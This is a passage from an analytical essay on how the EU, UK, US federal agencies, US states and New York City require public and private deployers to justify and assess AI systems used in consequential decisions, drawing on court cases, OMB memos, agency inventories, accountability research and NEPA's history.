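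Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. This is a better reason for delaying providers' duties than for delaying fundamental rights impact assessments. Providers use the standards to build compliant systems, but a city does not need them to describe whom its welfare software might harm. These problems do affect deployers somewhat, because they need providers' information to assess risks and a regulator to receive the form. Even so, the EU could have required deployers to write the assessments on time and submit them later.

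EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, called the package "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". Apart from the date, though, the main change to the FRIA is modest. A deployer may now cite or copy relevant parts of its DPIA instead of writing the same thing twice. This is sensible if both documents need the same description of a system. But it also makes it easier to answer a question about people's rights with a paragraph about data security, much as Canada's employment department reused its paragraph about a backlog.

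Another amendment could improve the evidence by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act previously allowed only providers to do this. Under strict safeguards, a welfare agency could now use such data to check whether its software wrongly refuses one ethnic group more often than others.

The Act requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for deployers. The Commission has asked for comments on a draft, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Several other organisations have produced their own materials:

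- ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* takes public authorities through five phases and includes a questionnaire.
- Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises EU-funded researchers, with a notice that the advice is not official EU guidance.
- Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each right a system affects, as Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reported in October.

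Gill-Pedro worries that a standard method could turn a political choice into a technical exercise. A template doesn't have to do that, and it will probably help a small council with no human rights lawyer write a better assessment. But the council can't decide from a score for each right whether it should want the system at all. Nobody will have to complete a FRIA until December 2027, so there are no compulsory assessments yet from which to judge how seriously deployers take them.

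### Britain's guidance and looser data rules

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and has relied mostly on guidance. Some of it addresses the decision to automate more directly than a FRIA does. According to Sales, the government has told public authorities to consider first whether AI is right for the task, and reminded them that it "is not an all-purpose solution". Its procurement guidelines recommend an impact assessment that includes conditions for ending use of the system. For instance, an ambulance service could promise to switch off its agent if the agent missed more than 6% of emergencies in any month.

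No authority has to follow this advice. The main criticism, Sales reports, is that without enforcement the pressure to save money is likely to override everything else. In a 2024 National Audit Office survey, 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI, so many of them will have to decide how much weight to give the advice.

Britain kept the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 limited it to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as medical records. For other significant decisions, an organisation can now rely on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, but it must tell people about the decisions, let them make their case, have a human intervene if they ask and allow them to contest the result.

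The ambulance service would gain little from this, because its agent works with callers' symptoms. A lender or a housing office that uses only income and address records would gain much more, because it no longer needs to fit its system into one of the three old exceptions. The safeguards mostly help people after the software has made a decision about them, so Green's objection to reviews on request applies to them too.

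Deployers also have little case law to follow. Sales notes that most complaints go first to the regulator, and that much of the litigation takes place in a tribunal that can't set binding precedents. The 2025 changes had not reached the courts when he spoke that August.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

In April 2017, South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition ahead of a national rollout. Cameras captured the faces of people in public places, and software compared them with a watchlist of police images. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two of the deployments. He lost in the Divisional Court but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. Sales discusses two of the grounds.

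One was the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Before a court considers whether an interference with that right is proportionate, it checks that the interference is "in accordance with the law", which means that clear and accessible rules must protect people from arbitrary treatment. The police pointed to data protection law, a national code on surveillance cameras and their own policies. The Court of Appeal found "fundamental deficiencies" in these rules because they left individual officers too much choice about whom to look for and where to put the cameras.

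The other ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Divisional Court had seen no evidence that the software was biased, and concluded that the police had nothing more to do. But the Court of Appeal held that the police had a continuing duty to find out whether it was biased, and had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent checks, that it did not have an unacceptable racial bias.

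Under this second finding, a public authority can't rely on the absence of complaints or on a supplier's assurances, and must look for evidence before it knows whether there is a problem. In the invented example, the ruling would require the ambulance service to investigate how the agent performs for callers of different ethnic backgrounds. That investigation could well have uncovered the extra misses among people who speak little English.

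But the police could meet both requirements and still not explain why they needed facial recognition. Narrower watchlists, written rules about locations and a good test for bias would largely answer the court's objections, but they would not show that the cameras found more suspects than officers would have found for the same money.

### A benefit rule designed for a computer

British judges came closer to examining a reason for automation in *Johnson*, another Court of Appeal case from 2020. It concerned Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes that falls as their earnings rise. The regulations counted whatever pay a claimant received in each monthly assessment period, regardless of when they had done the work, so that a computer could calculate the benefit.

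This caused problems when payday fell on a weekend. Suppose a woman is paid on the 1st of each month, the day her assessment period begins. If 1 August is a Saturday, her employer pays her on Friday 31 July. The system then counts two salaries for July and none for August, so her July benefit falls sharply even though her salary hasn't changed. This is almost the opposite of Robodebt's averaging, which treated uneven earnings as if they were steady.

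The government defended the rule partly by arguing that a system serving millions of people needed simple inputs. Sales explains that the court rejected this argument and called it "perverse" to ignore claimants' circumstances and cause them considerable hardship. The court ruled that no reasonable decision-maker could justify the arrangement.

*Johnson* shows that administrative convenience does not always justify automation. It also shows how severe the harm may have to be before a court intervenes. The claimants had to prove irrationality, which is generally harder than showing that a measure was disproportionate. The software also followed the regulations exactly, so the flaw was easy to demonstrate with a calendar and a payslip. A claimant who suspected that an AI agent was misjudging her would find it much harder to learn how.

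### What judicial review could add

In *AI and Public Law*, a November lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) expects courts to fill some of the gaps left by legislation. He says officials should first ask whether the law allows automated decisions at all. When a statute gives a decision to a minister, officials in the department can normally make it on the minister's behalf, but nobody should assume that software can. Where a statute grants discretion, an authority may also break the law by following the software's output without considering the individual case.

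Sales doubts that AI can yet judge whether someone is "of good character". Language models have weakened that objection, as they weakened Green's. But Parliament gave the decision to a particular person, so it is still unclear whether even a very capable model has the legal power to make it.

Sales also suggests what courts should examine when an official has relied on a system. They would ask whether the official considered:

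- whether the information the system uses has an explainable and justifiable connection to the purpose;
- how accurately it performs in live use;
- how much the decision depends on things the system doesn't take into account;
- how uncertain the causal link is between its inputs and its prediction.

An authority that could answer these points would have much of the evidence for a good justification, but not a comparison of the system with its staff. Sales adds that courts could require authorities to take reasonable steps to examine the risk of bias before choosing a system. If a problem seemed to affect many people, judges could also make the authority explain how the system works and what results it produces, because the authority has information that the claimant lacks.

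British law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but it gives them an incentive to record them. Courts distrust explanations that an official produces only after being sued, especially when no record from the time supports them. Sales makes this point about decisions in individual cases, and it seems at least as strong for the decision to automate. An ambulance service that compared its agent with assisted staff before launch could show the judge the results, while one that bought the agent without making that comparison would have to reconstruct its reasons after being sued.

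In his August lecture, Sales argued that judgments also guide authorities that never go to court, because government lawyers apply them to new policies. That is plausible, and those lawyers can take a clear requirement to test for bias from *Bridges*. But they can't learn much from two prominent cases about when to replace people.

Judicial review also depends on someone noticing the problem in time. Claimants must normally apply promptly, and within three months at most, which is very little time to gather evidence about an opaque system. Sales wants judges to extend the deadline more readily. He also suggests that if courts find that a system has treated thousands of people unlawfully, they may have to give the authority time to fix "an expensive and generally effective AI system" rather than force it to scrap the system. For the ambulance service, a ruling might come a year after the launch,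 when most of the call handlers had left.

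## What do US rules require, and what happened at the first federal deadline?

American federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to add safeguards to their most consequential AI systems or stop using them. The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which also sets management policy for other agencies. The rule requires each agency to document a system's purpose and expected benefits. Private companies face different rules, which vary by state.

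### One rule under two presidents

OMB has issued two versions of the rule. The Biden administration's version was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025).

The two memos are more alike than the change of president would suggest. Friedler and Selbst (2025) found in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the second memo kept most of the first one's structure, including the duty to stop using systems that don't comply. The largest changes they identified were a more explicit focus on managing risk and less attention to bias and equity. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo and may be inclined to see its influence, but the texts support the comparison.

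Both memos apply their safeguards when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The 2024 memo sorted these systems into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and the 2025 memo calls them all "high-impact". Each memo also lists uses that OMB presumes qualify, such as emergency services and decisions about benefits, though an agency can decide that a particular system doesn't. Each agency has a chief AI officer, a senior official who oversees the process.

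| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit | Measure the benefit, or describe it if measurement isn't feasible | Measure or describe the benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" |
| Other ways to do the task | Show that AI is better suited than the alternatives, if the agency can't measure the benefit | No comparison required beyond existing processes |
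| Weighing benefits against risks | Don't use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks | Describe the potential impacts of using and not using AI, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Taking a presumed use out of the category | The chief AI officer decides, after a written risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official" notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Pilots with real users | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration, and certified by the chief AI officer |
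| Waivers | The chief AI officer may grant one if a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same |
| Systems that don't comply | Stop using them | Safely discontinue them |

The second row contains the closest thing to a justification duty in either memo. Under the 2024 memo, agencies had to show that AI was "better suited" than the alternatives only when they couldn't quantify its benefits. The ambulance service in the earlier example could count missed emergencies, so it might not have had to make that comparison. Under the 2025 memo, it would have to compare the agent with its existing process. The agent would pass that comparison, and the service would not have to mention that staff assisted by the agent would do even better.

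The 2025 memo is therefore stricter in requiring every agency with a high-impact system to compare that system with present practice, but weaker in dropping the instruction not to use AI whose benefits don't meaningfully outweigh its risks. An official could sign off on a system with a small benefit and a large risk, provided the agency had carried out the required practices.

Under the new memo, agencies also no longer have to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, or let people choose a human instead of AI where practicable. Agencies must still offer a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

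Neither memo would have covered Robodebt, because both exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The memos also don't require agencies to publish their impact assessments. Canadians can read a department's reasons for automating, even if those reasons are thin, while Americans usually see only an entry in the agency's annual inventory of AI uses. The independent reviewer works for the same agency and can raise concerns but cannot block the system.

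Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that OMB's memos bind federal agencies. But M-25-21 states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so someone harmed by an AI system would struggle to enforce it in court.

### The case for fewer barriers

The Trump administration argues that excessive caution about AI keeps agencies from serving people better and spending less. The White House fact sheet on the new policy, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, promises to end "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and replace a "risk-averse" approach with one that favours innovation. The administration says agencies should concentrate their scrutiny on high-impact systems and otherwise use their existing approval process for information technology instead of adding another.

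The fact sheet's best example is a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that helps clinicians find lung growths during cancer screening. If the tool finds growths that clinicians would have missed, patients could die because of a slow approval process. Sunstein and others make this argument about delay, and it is strongest in medicine, where an agency can check whether the tool helps.

Federal hiring is another example. In an August 2026 memo, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, argued that failing to use AI might be harming the "efficiency and quality" of recruitment. The agency's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact, even though AI that complemented human judgment led to better outcomes. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reported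 both statements. If Starr is right, agencies were spending time on assessments the rule did not require.

Staff cuts have added a more practical argument. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas, who also wanted more national regulation of AI, would let agents run without a person only if the agency gave them minimal privileges, monitored them continuously and had a good system for managing risk. These conditions are sensible for network security, but an agent with minimal privileges can still give a farmer the wrong answer about a loan.

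The administration's policy also gives chief AI officers two jobs that can conflict. The fact sheet calls them "change agents and AI advocates", while the memo makes them responsible for granting waivers and overseeing compliance. An officer whose success depends on how much AI the agency adopts has little reason to slow a doubtful project.

### What agencies did by 3 April 2026

Agencies had plenty of warning. The 2024 memo had already set a deadline of 1 December that year, with extensions of up to a year, and many of its requirements carried over to the new one. When the 2026 deadline arrived, a news outlet that covers federal technology asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* combined their answers with what they had published in their inventories. These are the main results:

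| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. Retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. |
| Labor | Reported full compliance and listed one high-impact use. Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review. |
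| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot. Gave no information about an appeal process for the other two. |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement. |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use. Its inventory did not sort uses by risk. |
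| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses. |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Did not respond to FedScoop and had not posted updated inventories. |

The last row matters most because two of the silent departments, Homeland Security and Justice, can detain people. High-impact systems made up 23% of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory and 36% of Justice's, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and check their identities against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this did not excuse the department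 because officials had known the deadline was coming.

The best evidence that the rule is workable comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported on 90 of its high-impact systems. Its high-impact systems include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. But a completed field shows only that someone entered an answer, not whether a tool finds more cancers than clinicians did without it.

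FedScoop identified only one waiver in use. The Energy Department had waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so the review requirement didn't apply to it anyway. Few agencies needed a waiver if they could reclassify a system or miss the deadline instead.

Agencies did end some systems, including one at State and perhaps several at Veterans Affairs and Labor. NASA told FedScoop that it had removed uses that didn't meet the requirements, so the duty to stop probably had some effect. But agencies also retire software for other reasons, such as cost or a better replacement, and FedScoop's account doesn't identify any system that an agency ended because an assessment showed that people did the job better.

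### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. The inventory included over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and now described the safeguards for most of the deployed ones. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found several changes that were hard to explain.

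Customs and Border Protection had earlier labelled its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity system high-impact and described its safeguards. In July it downgraded the system without giving a reason and erased the descriptions. The 2025 memo requires agencies to publish a summary of each such decision and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought this might be the most troubling entry because the agency had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it".

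The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and meet some other conditions. ICE also removed every entry about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". If officers were still using the tool in the same way, relabelling it would have ended the paperwork without reducing the risk to drivers.

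Another entry showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, though the earlier inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Bowman praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. But people had been interviewed with the tool for a year before the inventory disclosed its use.

The department also retired two high-impact ICE tools. One, the Hurricane Score, had been used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. The other had screened job applicants' résumés since January 2026. Wang and colleagues would have objected to the Hurricane Score on principle because it predicted what individuals would do. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that the score had not helped as ICE intended. She may be right, but outsiders can only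 guess because the agency doesn't publish why it starts or stops using a system.

### What a new label can prove

An agency that downgrades an AI system shortly before or after a deadline may be evading safeguards just as they become compulsory. Or the deadline may have prompted officials to review a label they had applied carelessly, since an over-broad label wastes effort. The timing fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires examining the system itself.

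The Energy Department's two downgrades were for Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The first is an office assistant. If staff use it to draft emails and summarise meetings, it is hardly the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and the department was probably right to change the label. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because staff can build their own agents with it, and the proper label depends on what those agents do.

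The Department of Health and Human Services labeled only two of the nearly 450 uses in its 2025 inventory high-impact, and neither was in operation yet. The year before, it had put four uses in the equivalent categories. FedScoop found three of those four in the new inventory, all without the high-impact label.

One of the three is an AI agent from the data company Palantir that processes records of children whom the government has separated from their parents. It extracts the parents' details from scanned notices and checks whether anything is missing. The department said it downgraded the tool because it only extracts data and is not the principal basis for a decision. That is accurate but incomplete. The tool may well help families, since the earlier manual tracking was inconsistent, but if it copied a parent's details wrongly, staff could lose time looking for the wrong person.

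The fourth use sorted reports about the safety of children who had left the department's care. In 2024 the department said the AI would recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete. The inventory doesn't show whether the department removed the ranking feature or only the sentence about it. Removing the feature would have made the system less risky and justified a lower label, but if the department removed only the sentence, the children lost a safeguard while the risk stayed the same.

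Homeland Security gave a similar reason for ELITE, another Palantir tool, which is meant to improve leads for immigration officers. The department said the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data", FedScoop reported. Even so, those addresses may determine which homes officers visit.

The phrase "principal basis" causes much of this trouble, because it depends on how staff use an output as well as on what the software produces. An agency could test this by giving two groups of officers the same files, showing only one group the AI's recommendation, and comparing their decisions. If the decisions hardly differed, a low label would be reasonable, but if the recommendation changed one decision in five, the agency would struggle to call it a minor aid. The memo doesn't require such a test before a downgrade, and the public explanations at Health and Human Services were about two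 sentences each.

Comparing agencies can't settle the matter either, because their work differs. Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, labelled 59% of its uses high-impact, while NASA, which explores space, labelled one of 425. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that agencies report on themselves inconsistently, and that some uses lack an identifier that would let researchers follow them from year to year. The total is also growing fast. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put it at 3,611, up from 1,757 in 2024. An agency's low share of high-impact uses is therefore only a reason to look at its entries.

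### Narrower readings and outside checks

Since the deadline, the government has encouraged agencies to use the high-impact label less. In an August memo, the Office of Personnel Management concluded that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact, even though OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes hiring and pre-employment screening. It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, examines the logic and adopts the AI's work, the justification for the decision comes from the official's own review.

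This argument is subtler than the claim that human oversight removes the risk, which the OMB memo rules out by allowing a system to be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But the argument depends on the review being independent. An official with 400 applications may read the AI's summaries and open only the files it recommends. Nobody would then have independently reviewed the rejected applicants, and research on automation bias gives little reason to expect a busy official to notice a good candidate the software ranked low.

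Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but told FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without receiving the label. Both Anex-Ries and the Office of Personnel Management point out that labeled systems are still allowed. They must undergo testing, an impact assessment and monitoring, and a hiring tool that works well should be able to meet those requirements.

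The Small Business Administration's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has since challenged one of these decisions. The agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the system was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not listed the pilot in its inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

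The inspector general had the better argument, since OMB's list expressly includes loans and the detection of fraud against government services. A small pilot might still qualify for the exemption, but only if the chief AI officer certified it. The agency seems to have reported no high-impact uses in April because it had not looked for them. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to set up a process for identifying such uses.

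The tax service also had gaps. In September, auditors found that it had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). Auditors can question an agency's staff and read documents that journalists never see, so they are better placed to tell a correction from an evasion. But they usually arrive after the system is in use, and they can only recommend changes.

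### Private companies in California and Colorado

The federal memos don't apply to private hospitals, lenders or employers, which have to look to state law instead. Of the two best-known state laws, California's is more developed.

California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Larger businesses must write a risk assessment before they use this technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. They have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. From 1 January 2027, they must also tell people about the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out.

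The assessment must state a specific purpose and specific benefits, so "improving our services" is too general. It must also describe the harm to people's privacy and the safeguards, and record whether the business will go ahead. The stated goal is to stop data processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The assessment comes closer to a justification than Europe's fundamental rights assessment, which does not cover benefits. But a lender could complete it without comparing its software with its loan officers or explaining why it had not given them the software as an aid.

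California's rules have a version of the "principal basis" problem too. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A lender can stay outside that definition if an employee understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Whether a busy employee actually reviews decisions this way is as hard to verify as it is in a federal hiring office.

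Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to write annual impact assessments covering a system's purpose, benefits and risks of discrimination. It did not ask why a company preferred software to people. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review, and drops the impact assessment. (New York City's law on hiring software takes another approach and requires a bias audit.)

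The federal government has tried to override state rules like these. A budget bill would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's act for criticism. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a business in California still has to write its assessment unless Congress or a court intervenes.

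## Does a written justification change decisions when nobody can refuse it?

Most of the rules described so far let the deployer judge its own justification. A Canadian deputy head or an American agency official can read a weak case for automation and sign it anyway. The duty to write a justification might still change the decision, either because writing down the reasons makes people reconsider them or because they expect outsiders to read the result. The evidence suggests both happen, but only under conditions most AI rules don't yet meet.

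### When having to explain makes people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many psychology experiments on people who expected to justify their judgments to someone else, and found no general benefit. People thought more self-critically when they learned about their audience before forming an opinion and didn't know its views. It also helped if they believed the audience was well informed, had a good reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and how they had reached their view. People who knew the audience's views tended to agree with them, and those who had already committed themselves to a view tended to look for arguments to defend it.

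An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows how much it matters when people learn that they must justify a judgment. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the evidence against the defendant first, and others read the evidence in the defendant's favour first. The order should have made no difference, but people who didn't expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first. A second group, told before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, didn't show this bias. A third group was told only after reading the evidence and was just as biased as the people with nothing to explain, presumably because they had already decided what the evidence meant.

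An ambulance service could repeat either half of this experiment. If its managers know they will have to compare an agent with assisted staff before they meet any suppliers, they may collect the right figures and notice when the figures are bad. If they get the form after signing the contract, they will probably use it to defend the contract. The audience also matters, because managers will know which answer their executive wants if the executive has already announced the savings.

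Careful thought doesn't always improve decisions, either. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which people who had to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account. Similarly, a long form mostly about data storage could distract its readers from the number of missed heart attacks.

Most of this research used students in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real advertising agency staff, and the results differed considerably from the laboratory findings. Having to answer to others sometimes led managers to emphasise what those people would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance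 reviews.

A ten-month forecasting tournament later challenged the advice to ask people about their reasoning. The organisers randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters held accountable for their reasoning did better than those held accountable for neither, but those held accountable for accuracy did better still. Most impact assessments ask only for reasoning. The ambulance service would have a stronger incentive to be honest if it also had to predict how many emergencies its agent would miss, and someone checked the prediction a year later.

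### Fifty years of environmental impact statements

The longest test of such a duty is the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, which became law in 1970. Before American federal agencies build, fund or approve a project that could significantly affect the environment, they must write an *environmental impact statement* that describes the likely effects and the alternatives. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments, publishes a final version and then records its decision.

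The U.S. Supreme Court explained the limits of this duty in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989). The Forest Service had approved the idea of a ski resort for up to 8,200 skiers at a time on public land in Washington State. The state's largest migratory deer herd wintered in the valley. The state's game department thought the area had more than 30,000 mule deer and could lose over half of them, while the Forest Service estimated a loss of up to 15%. Opponents sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a developed plan to protect the deer before it could grant a permit.

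The Supreme Court disagreed. NEPA prescribes a process and leaves the result to the agency, so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected every deer to be lost. NEPA prohibits "uninformed - rather than unwise" decisions, so an agency may make an unwise decision if it discloses the harm it expects. If an AI law worked the same way, the ambulance service could report that its agent missed far more emergencies among people who speak little English and still launch it.

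The Court nonetheless thought the procedure was "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". An agency that studies a project early is less likely to discover a serious problem after spending the money. Publication lets critics respond and gives other public bodies enough notice to act. In this case, the final statement included the game department's much more pessimistic estimate, so readers could see that the Forest Service's figure was in dispute.

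In 2025 the Supreme Court made these statements harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* was about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approves new railways had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court cancelled the approval because the board had not sufficiently considered the extra drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast. The Court reversed that ruling. According to the extracts from the opinion in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, judges should give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers, and an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the ruling gives agencies more power to set the scope of their own reviews.

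Agencies judge their own projects under NEPA, but under the threat of a lawsuit. Hite (2025) explains in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* that courts typically cancel an approval if the agency skipped the review altogether. After *Seven County*, a flawed review will not always lead to cancellation, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. Even so, the risk of losing several years in court gives agencies a reason to take objections seriously. A department that completes an AI questionnaire rarely faces a comparable risk, so a questionnaire would probably achieve less than NEPA has.

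Decisions have sometimes changed. *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016) compared companies' original proposals for oil and gas projects in four western states with the versions that agencies approved. The approved versions did substantially less harm to the environment. Most of the improvement came between the draft and final environmental impact statements, when outsiders comment, and very little came afterwards. Statements that considered a wider range of alternatives also produced larger reductions in harm.

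Ruple and Capone acknowledge that other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, and changes in technology or prices may explain part of the improvement, but they don't think these explain all of it. Companies might also have asked for more than they wanted because they expected to bargain. And agencies may consider more alternatives when a project is controversial, so the controversy could have caused some of the reductions. Still, the improvements clustered around the public comments, and there would be no obvious reason for that if they had come mainly from new technology.

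All this causes delay. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality calculated that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. Construction of the Utah railway had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled, more than three years after the board approved the project. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* explains that agencies wrote longer statements in the hope of surviving scrutiny in court. Congress responded in 2023 by limiting most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and by requiring agencies to finish within two years. The threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to make agencies write more as well as think more, and a 3,600-page justification is hardly more useful to the public than none.

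### New York City's hiring law

The best-studied rule for private companies that use AI is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote must have the tools independently audited for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law doesn't require employers to explain why they prefer software to recruiters, so it is not a full justification duty. But like most such duties, it relies on disclosure and leaves the decision with the deployer.

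The main figure in each audit is an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though the employer could face a lawsuit under other laws.

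*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reported what applicants could find five months after the law took effect. The researchers had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results, they counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

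These numbers don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and some may have sent their notices by email. Others may have decided that their tools fell outside the legal definition, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the lack of an audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

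Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, but an audit that shows a low ratio could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination case. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8, although the auditors they cite thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. The published results are therefore probably better than those of the market as a whole. The law made the worst tools less likely to come to light because employers risked more by publishing a bad audit than by withholding it.

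Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger collection, 116 audits from 44 reports, and found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less favourable than the earlier result but doesn't contradict it, because each audit contains many ratios. Some employers therefore published unfavourable figures, and the law did not require them to do anything more.

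### What the city did to enforce it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcement, and took advice from the city's technology office when it wrote the detailed rules. In June 2025, its commissioner told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and had received no new resources for the job. The commissioner also said that the department had not received many complaints and planned to continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

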